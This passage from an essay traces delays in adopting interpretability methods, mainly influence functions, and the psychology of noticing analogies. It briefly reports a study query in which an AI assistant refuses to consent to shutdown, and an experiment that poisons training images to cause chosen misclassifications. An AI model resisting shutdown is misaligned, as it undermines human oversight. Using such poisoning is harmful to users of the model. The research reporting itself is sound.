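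Brain researchers had encountered a similar bias earlier, because measurement noise makes two patterns look further apart than they are. Kriegeskorte recommends in his slides estimating each difference twice from separate recordings and multiplying the two estimates. Noise that is independent between the recordings then cancels on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* addresses the dependence on stimuli with tests of whether a result would hold for new stimuli as well as new people. These tests help only if the new stimuli resemble the old ones. If size and brightness vary together throughout the collection a researcher draws from, resampling will not separate them.

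Researchers have not settled on which similarity measure to use. Klabunde and colleagues catalogued more than thirty by Williams's count, and many give different numbers for the same data. Kornblith and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the problem is ill-defined, because nobody has established which aspects of a representation a similarity score should capture. Klabunde and colleagues advise comparing outputs as well, since networks can have similar activations but different outputs, or the reverse.

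The methods remain popular despite the criticisms. In 2025, Williams described RSA as a mainstay of computational neuroscience and counted more than 1,600 citations of CKA. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* follows the 2008 procedure almost exactly, comparing responses to 24 objects in fMRI, EEG and the layers of an image network. In machine learning, *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of how much models forget when they learn new tasks, uses CKA and a newer variant that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both networks. According to Williams, brain researchers and machine learning researchers still seldom cite each other's versions, and many think they are different methods.

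## Influence functions, where computation was the stated obstacle

Influence functions start from a network's training examples, whereas the methods in the earlier sections all start from its activations. They estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, which indicates the examples most responsible for a prediction. The statistician Frank Hampel described the idea in 1974, in work on robust estimation. Around 1980, R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg used it to find the data points that most affect a regression, in datasets as small as 24 points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to neural networks and suggested why machine learning researchers had used it so little.

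### The formula and its cost

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. If one example z receives a little extra weight ε, the best weights shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The Hessian, H, is a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, with one row and one column for each weight in the model. It measures how steeply the average loss curves, and so how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the other examples. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

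For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². Here H is 1 and the gradient for the data point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence of that point is 6. The formula predicts that removing the point will change the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the remaining numbers average 2. With a thousand data points, the error would be about 0.1 per cent of the change.

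To trace a prediction, a researcher multiplies by a second gradient. Removing z changes the loss on a test example by roughly

(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If this is positive, z was helping the model with that test example.

The difficulty is computing and inverting the Hessian H, which takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p weights. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.5 million weights, so its Hessian has 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about 2.6 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The inversion alone would take a good consumer graphics card from 2017 about 50 years.

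### Avoiding the Hessian

The formula needs only H⁻¹ multiplied by one vector, and there are ways to compute that product without forming H. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) showed how to compute Hv exactly for any vector v in about the time a gradient takes. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, so differentiating the usual gradient calculation gives Hv. In a 1993 draft, Pearlmutter had noted that even storing the Hessian of a large network is difficult. At about the same time, *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix* described another method that needs a similar amount of computation.

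A further step turns products with H into a product with its inverse. One option is the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of equations, which finds the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. Another is to repeat the update

r ← v + r − Hr

starting from r = v. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, the successive values would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each update normally requires a pass through all the training data. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced LiSSA, an algorithm for convex problems that replaces H at each step with an estimate from a small random sample. Koh and Liang combined LiSSA with Pearlmutter's products. They needed one such calculation for each prediction, followed by a dot product with the gradient of each training example.

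### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang first checked the estimates against retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, a model with 7,840 weights, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. LiSSA, a sampling-based approximation, was accurate with 50,000 random draws, fewer than the 55,000 training examples. They then tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

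Influence functions also showed that two models could classify the same picture of a fish correctly for different reasons. One model relied on training images with similar pixels. The other, built on a large image network called Inception, used the distinctive features of clownfish, and one of its most helpful training images showed a dog.

In another experiment, they used influence to find changes to training images, invisible to a viewer, that would make the Inception model misclassify a chosen test image. They retrained only the model's top layer. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 57 per cent of 591 test images, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

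Koh and Liang also planted a fault in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children. For one of these errors, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

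### How much of the delay cost explains

Koh and Liang wrote that "one obstacle to adoption" was that influence functions require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and assume that the model is differentiable and convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, with no separate local minima.

| Ingredient | Published | Years until 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hampel's influence function | 1974 | 43 |
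| Cook and Weisberg's regression diagnostics | 1980 | 37 |
| Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector products | 1994 | 23 |
| Martens's use of conjugate gradients in deep learning | 2010 | 7 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 |
| LiSSA | 2016 | 1 |

The adjusted delay is about 13 months when counted from LiSSA, which fits the missing-precondition explanation very well. But Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients, not LiSSA, for their convolutional network, so that test could have been run several years earlier. It hardly needed either method, because the network had only 2,616 weights. Its Hessian has 6.8 million entries and takes up 27 megabytes, and a good workstation of the late 1990s could have inverted it in minutes. Koh and Liang kept the network small because they had to retrain it many times to check the estimates.

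The amount of computation needed therefore explains the delay well for large networks but poorly for small ones, for which researchers had already made similar calculations. *Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron*, from 1992, listed fast retraining after a small change in the training data among the uses of its algorithm. In 1996 *Linear unlearning for cross-validation* proposed a way to approximate the effect of leaving out each example, because training a separate network every time took too much computation. If that counts as the first use, the raw delay from Hampel falls to 22 years. Koh and Liang did not include this work in their list of earlier uses, so they may not have known about it.

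The 1996 work aimed to estimate how well a network would perform on new data. Few people at the time seem to have wanted to trace a single prediction back to its training examples. Koh and Liang did so because the best-performing models had become hard to explain. Some of the wait before 2012 may therefore have occurred because people expected to gain little.

Statisticians already wanted to know how a fitted model depends on each data point, and a neural network is a fitted model, so the match was easy to state. Machine learning researchers had also used influence functions since at least 2004 to study the robustness of kernel methods, another family of models. Researchers not knowing about the method, or not seeing that it applied to neural networks, is therefore a less likely explanation for the delay than it was for mediation analysis.

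Convexity was a different kind of obstacle, because nobody had removed it by 2017. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a step known as damping, and tested whether the estimates still worked. Other researchers could have done the same earlier, but theory gave them little reason to expect success. The method spread quickly after the 2017 paper. By 2020 researchers had used it to study bias in word vectors and to explain the predictions of language classifiers (*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, 2020).

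### Estimates that fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. If the loss is flat in some direction, H is zero there and the formula divides by zero. If the loss curves downwards, the formula gives a shift in the wrong direction.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, on a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Approximating the Hessian cannot have caused these failures, since they used the exact Hessian.

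They then tested larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a network like Koh and Liang's but 0.24 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable standard on ImageNet, because two more passes through the unchanged data shifted the loss on one test image by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

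Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates were accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch into five parts. Three of these accounted for most of it:

- a network retrained from scratch can settle on a different solution;
- damping keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones;
- a partly trained network goes on improving during retraining, whether or not anyone has removed an example.

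The errors from treating the change as a straight line and from solving the equations approximately were much smaller.

They proposed comparing the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. To compute it, a researcher starts from the trained weights θˢ and minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θˢ|²

where Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained network's prediction. The middle term makes the network worse on z, while the other two keep its predictions and weights close to where they were. The corresponding influence formula replaces H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, plus damping, so the inverse always exists.

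| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining figures probably look especially bad because Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples per network. Koh and Liang had tested the most influential examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

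The reply justifies some uses of the method. Finding mislabelled examples requires only a useful ranking, which the PBRF can supply. But the PBRF is the wrong quantity for determining whether a network would have learned something at all without certain data, because it holds the network close to what it has already learned. The dispute continued after the reply. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates.

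### Language models with billions of weights

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to one with 52 billion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a project at Anthropic. They replaced LiSSA, which can need thousands of steps for every prediction, with EK-FAC, a 2018 approximation that builds on K-FAC, a method James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 for training networks.

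K-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC approximates this part with two tables of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and inverts them separately. EK-FAC then corrects K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction. The tables have to be computed only once per model. On a model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did.

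Calculating the gradients of all the training examples was another bottleneck, because it would take as much computation as training the model. The team either preselected 10,000 passages that shared words with the query or scanned at least 10 million passages for many queries at once.

One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about survival and farewell, including a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal. In general, the influential passages for larger models were related to the query more abstractly. No single passage dominated. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 per cent of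 passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the models do not usually reproduce a few memorised texts.

Word order mattered more than expected. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

The study covered only part of the training data and left out the weights of the attention layers. It also examined models before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Grosse and colleagues validated their estimates against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF describes real training. They expected the PBRF to miss important events such as the formation of complex circuits.

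### The method in 2025 and 2026

Influence functions are now an active research area with their own software, such as *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for tracing the outputs of large language models to training data. Researchers are also combining them with other parts of interpretability. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability methods to improve attribution, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence to weight the data for steering a model through its activations. One of Grosse's shortcuts has gained some support. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention weights in a small language model made up 25 per cent of the weights it analysed but contributed only 14.5 per cent of the influence.

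Confidence in the results has not kept pace with the ability to compute them. Barez and colleagues write that the original form of the method performs poorly in practice, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted language models' training data. High scores can also be misleading. If a researcher studies an unusual grammatical construction using a sentence about birds, the highest-scoring training sentences might be about birds rather than share the construction. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining data had not checked whether high-scoring examples had the relevant property.

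Other methods give different estimates. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model briefly towards and away from a generated text and measure how the model's loss on its training data changes. They call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem". *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data.

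Retraining could settle many of these disagreements, but it still requires a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, validating the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, or nearly eight months on a single processor.

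## Experiments on knowing a method and noticing that it applies

By the time researchers applied influence functions to large neural networks, the algorithms had improved, computing had become cheaper, and more people wanted to explain individual predictions. Nobody can rerun those years with only one of these changes to see which mattered, and the same is true of every historical delay. Psychologists who study analogy can avoid this problem by teaching everyone the same solution and varying only whether they tell people to use it.

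### The general and the tumour

The standard experiment uses a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

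Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with a similar structure. A general wants to capture a fortress with roads running out from it like the spokes of a wheel. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. He sends a small group down each road, and the groups all reach the fortress at the same time.

In one experiment, 76 per cent of students who had read this story and knew it might help found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 per cent of students who had no story.

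A later experiment hid the connection between the general's story and the tumour problem. In what looked like a memory test, 27 students memorised three stories, the second of which was the general's, and wrote each one down. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. Twelve of them were also told in writing that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which story or what the hint was.

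| Condition | Students who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story (from the earlier experiment) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Story, no hint | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Story and hint | 11 of 12 (92%) |

Both groups remembered the story about equally well. Students recalled an average of about 32 of its 43 statements with the hint and 34 without it, and all 27 remembered that the roads spread out like spokes. The hint did not mention rays or tumours. The difference between 20 and 92 per cent therefore measures a failure to notice that the story applied. The share who noticed without the hint may be even lower than 20 per cent, because two of the three successful students gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories.

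These groups were small, and other versions of the experiment gave less extreme results. When students memorised only the general's story, 43 per cent found the solution before the hint and 76 per cent had found it by the end. In Pedone's (2001) summary of the 1980 results and a 1983 follow-up, about 10 per cent of participants solved the problem without a story, about 30 per cent with one, and roughly another 50 per cent after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later replicated the effect of the hint.

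If 10 per cent would have found the solution anyway, the story helped 20 per cent of people without a hint and 70 per cent with one, so fewer than a third of those who could benefit from the story did so without a hint. In terms of the four explanations, the group without a story represents lack of awareness, and the group with a story but no hint represents an unrecognised match. About 20 per cent of people did not find the solution even with both the story and the hint, so knowing that a method is relevant is not always enough to apply it.

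Researchers who are stuck on a problem may still fail to recognise its solution when they meet it. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story. Two students solved it in that time. Another 35 per cent solved it after reading the story, and a further 30 per cent only after the hint, so having the problem in mind did not make students more likely to notice the match. Christensen and Schunn (2005) got a more hopeful result with other puzzles. Their participants did better on previously unsolved problems after coming across an analogous cue, although nobody had told them it was relevant.

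### Why the right example does not come to mind

People who can use an analogy still have to think of it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, found that the similarities that remind people of an old story differ from the ones they consider important.

In one story from the experiment, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. She gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Students read 20 stories of this kind, mixed with 12 others. A week later they read a new set and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind.

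Some of the new stories kept the plot but changed the characters. In one, a country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Other stories had similar characters but a different plot. In one of these, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise of safety, and he later kills her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. Other students rated how sound each match was, meaning how well a reader could use one story to predict what happens in the other.

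| What the new story shared with the old one, besides single events | Recalled the old story | Soundness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters raised recall by 44 percentage points whether or not the plots matched, while a matching plot raised it by only 3. The soundness ratings depended almost entirely on the plot. In a separate recognition test, people could use structure to tell good matches from poor ones, so they had not simply forgotten the plots or failed to store them.

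The size of the effect varies between studies. In the group's first experiment, 44 per cent recalled a story that shared only its plot with the new one, compared with 78 per cent when the characters were similar. Keith Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh found in 1987 that surface and structural similarity affected recall about equally in versions of the tumour problem. Gentner and her co-authors suggest that people solving a problem may discard useless memories before reporting them, which would hide some of the influence of surface similarity.

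They also built a computer model of such a memory, called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". It first makes a quick, crude comparison with everything in memory, then compares the structure of only the few best candidates. A good analogy with unfamiliar characters can drop out at the first stage, before the model compares structure.

If researchers' memories work in the same way, those studying a language model would have found it hard to think of causal mediation analysis. Patients who take aspirin have little in common with neurons that affect a pronoun, except for the causal structure. With sparse coding, both fields study neurons, but the neurons play opposite roles in the two uses of the method. This surface resemblance might have reminded researchers of the method and then led them to apply it the wrong way.

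### Two examples instead of one

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, looked for ways to make people notice the analogy. Asking people to summarise the general's story, telling them the principle behind it and adding a diagram all helped little. Giving them two stories with the same structure worked better. When they described what the stories had in common, many worked out a general rule, such as using several small forces from different directions when a single large force is impossible. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that people who wrote down a better rule were more likely to solve the tumour problem.

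According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), people are especially likely to retain such an abstract rule if it has a name. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues argue in *Reviving inert knowledge* (2009) that finding the common structure of present examples also helps people retrieve past events that share it. A researcher could therefore know a method for years but think of applying it to a new problem only after somebody describes that problem in general terms.

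This may be one reason sparse coding moved fairly quickly from word vectors to deep networks. Anyone who had seen it applied to photographs and then to words had two examples to compare. Goh cited the work on word vectors when he proposed using dictionary learning on deep networks, but it is unclear from his post whether he had compared it with the work on photographs.

A familiar solution can also keep people from considering others. Among students who had not read a story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2 per cent of those who had read about the general. Probes may have had a similar effect on interpretability researchers, who could already use them to answer many of their questions.

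### Analogies in working laboratories

The students in these experiments knew little about the subjects they had to connect. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied experts instead, by recording meetings in four molecular biology laboratories. The scientists used 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty were comparisons within the same organism, 57 were with another organism, and only two came from outside biology. The scientists used both of those to explain something to colleagues. One speaker compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

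Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists often used structural similarities, unlike people in many experiments on reminding. The scientists therefore did better than the students, but mostly within a single field. The recordings of their meetings can't show whether they overlooked useful methods from other fields, because nobody mentions an analogy they haven't thought of.

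The biologists could find some analogies by computer instead of having to remember them. To find out what a gene does, they could enter its sequence and search a database for similar genes in other organisms. If a similar gene had a known function, they could infer that their own gene might do the same job, and they could often copy the methods used to study the similar gene. Of the 57 analogies with other organisms, 31 came from similar genes.

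In *Harnessing analogies for creativity and problem solving*, Schunn writes that analogies were a key reason the multidisciplinary laboratories in Dunbar's research were much more successful than those whose members had similar backgrounds. This is consistent with the role specialists such as Nevo and Bricken played in interpretability. But Dunbar's sample of four laboratories was small, and the more diverse ones may have had other advantages.

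Dunbar's interviews also cast doubt on scientists' accounts of how they came to an idea, because after the meetings the scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had used. Participants in experiments are not always reliable either. In a 1931 study by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. When the experimenter brushed against one string as if by accident, many people thought of making it swing, but few reported using the hint. One of Gick and Holyoak's students attributed his solution to an advertisement about mending light bulbs with several lasers, but he also saw the connection with the general's story, and nobody could establish which had come first. Researchers may be similarly mistaken about the source of a method they borrowed.

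### From students to research communities

Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from one problem and a few stories. Research communities also have far more time than a student in an experiment, and only one member has to notice that a method applies. Suppose each person who knows both a method and a problem has a 5 per cent chance of connecting them. The chance that at least one person does is 14 per cent if three people know both, and 92 per cent if fifty do.

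This calculation treats their chances as independent. People who learned a method from the same textbook may all associate it with the same examples, in which case fifty of them could be little more likely than three to notice that it applies. Training in a subject also doesn't stop people from recalling problems that only look similar. Laura Novick found in 1988 that expert mathematicians often recalled such problems first, as novices did, but rejected them faster.

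The students also believed that the memory test had nothing to do with the tumour problem, whereas researchers may search for tools. But researchers also learn methods in one setting and meet problems in another. Gick and Holyoak suggested that a memory task might make people store a story with so much detail and exact wording that its general structure doesn't stand out. Someone who learned mediation analysis for an epidemiology exam could have stored it in a similar way.

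In other respects the experiments make borrowing look too easy. Once students had the hint, they needed only one idea from a short story, whereas researchers who wanted to run K-SVD on language models had to reprogram the algorithm to make it fast enough. Controlled experiments can show that knowing a method is often not enough, but we can't tell from their percentages how much of a 19-year delay came from people not noticing that the method applied.

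### Two literatures that had not met

Everyone in the tumour experiment had the relevant knowledge. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a case in which the pieces of knowledge existed but probably no one had combined them.

Raynaud's syndrome makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Some articles reported that fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, such as lowering its viscosity. Others suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Together they implied that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson published this argument in 1986. In 1987 he compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the blood changes and Raynaud's, and found that citations did not reveal the connection between the two groups.

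Anybody who had read both groups of articles could have drawn the conclusion without having to find an analogy. If fish oil causes a change and the change helps patients, then fish oil may help patients. Both groups discussed the same changes in the blood, so unfamiliar vocabulary would not have hidden the connection. This is a clearer example of lack of awareness than any of the delays in interpretability, because the missing step was for one person to read both groups of articles.

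Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on patients with Raynaud's. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes the trial, in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) quotes an earlier report of the trial, which concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and may delay the narrowing of their blood vessels.

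The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis, but 32 patients are too few to settle the question. It also does not prove that medical researchers would have missed the idea without him. If the Albany team thought of it independently, researchers were closer to connecting the two bodies of research than the citations suggested.

### Language models and unprompted retrieval

A language model trained on most published research has in effect read both of Swanson's groups of articles, but it may still resemble the students who knew the general's story and did not use it. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to test separately whether the model can map an analogy when the prompt supplies both parts and whether it retrieves the useful part when the prompt contains only the problem.

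The tumour problem is a poor test because its solution appears in many psychology texts, and a model may remember it. New problems would be better. The experimenter would first check that the model knows the relevant method, much as Gick and Holyoak checked their students' memory of the story. One group of trials would present the problem alone, and a second would add a hint that a method from another field might help. A third could name the field or the method. If a model succeeded only in the second and third groups, it would know the method but fail to notice that it applies.

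The experimenter would have to hide the source story among unrelated stories, as in the 1980 experiment, because putting it directly before the problem might act as a hint. Even that would test only whether a model can find something in its prompt. Retrieving a method it learned in training may be a different ability, and researchers do not yet understand well how models combine information from the prompt with what they learned in training.

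As of 2026, there is little evidence on whether language models retrieve analogies unprompted. They can complete many analogies when a prompt supplies both halves, though they make different errors from people. No study has produced an accepted figure for unprompted retrieval to compare with the 1980 figures of 20 and 92 per cent. Good results on supplied analogies don't show that models would retrieve them unprompted, because people rarely recalled matching plots even when they rated the matches as highly sound.

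Documented cases in which an AI system proposed a method from another field are no better as evidence, because outsiders can rarely establish who noticed that the method applied. A researcher who asks a model whether mediation analysis could help with GPT-2 has already made the connection. If the researcher instead asks how to find out whether GPT-2 uses the information that a probe detects, and the model suggests mediation analysis, the model has made it. An outsider would need the complete prompts to tell these cases apart. They would also need the model's other suggestions, because a researcher who picks one good idea from a hundred has helped recognize which method applies.

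Researchers could test this by training a capable model only on text from before 2020, describing to it the problem with probes, and seeing whether it proposes mediation analysis. A model trained on later text might only be repeating the paper by Vig and colleagues. It would be difficult to keep later work out of the training data while leaving enough text to make the model capable.

Gene databases are an older and clearer precedent. A computer retrieved the analogous gene, but biologists had decided what to search for and worked out what the match implied. The search succeeded because related genes often have similar sequences, and a program can compare sequences directly. Scientific methods have no common code like this. One field may write an equation in terms of pixels and another may write the same equation in terms of neurons, so a program that compares the wording of papers could miss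 the match, as people do.

### What wide reading would change

If most delays happen because researchers don't know a method exists, AI systems trained on nearly everything published should make those delays much shorter. They should suggest methods that the people asking had never heard of, and obscure papers should be almost as useful as famous ones. Some gaps would remain, because failed experiments often go unpublished and a model may retain little of a paper that appeared only once in its training data.

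Failures to notice that a known method applies would be harder to eliminate. Models would perform well when a prompt named the method and much worse when it described only the problem. But a researcher could list 1,000 methods and 1,000 problems and prompt a model with every pair, so that the model would not have to think of the method itself. A person could not consider that many pairs in a lifetime.

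The hard part would then be judging the results. Suppose 100 of these million pairs are worth pursuing. If the model recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the others, it will return 90 good suggestions and about 10,000 bad ones. People also follow poor analogies. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 24 students suggested that the general send small groups down the same road one after another. Ten of them then suggested spreading the rays over time, which does not work because the healthy tissue still receives the same treatment as the tumour.

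Wide reading would do little to speed up adoption when a method needs something that doesn't exist yet. An AI system might have proposed influence functions for large networks years before anybody could run them, but the proposal would have had to wait for better algorithms or faster computers. The system could shorten the wait if it also wrote the missing algorithm. If a missing requirement caused the delay, we would expect early proposals, followed by a burst of successful applications once the requirement was met.

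When researchers expect only a small gain from a method, whether they try it depends more on how much work it takes than on whether they know about it. AI systems that write and run experiments could reduce that work enough to make such methods worth testing. This would probably lead to many more trials like the one with K-SVD, in which an old algorithm performs about as well as the current one and few people switch.
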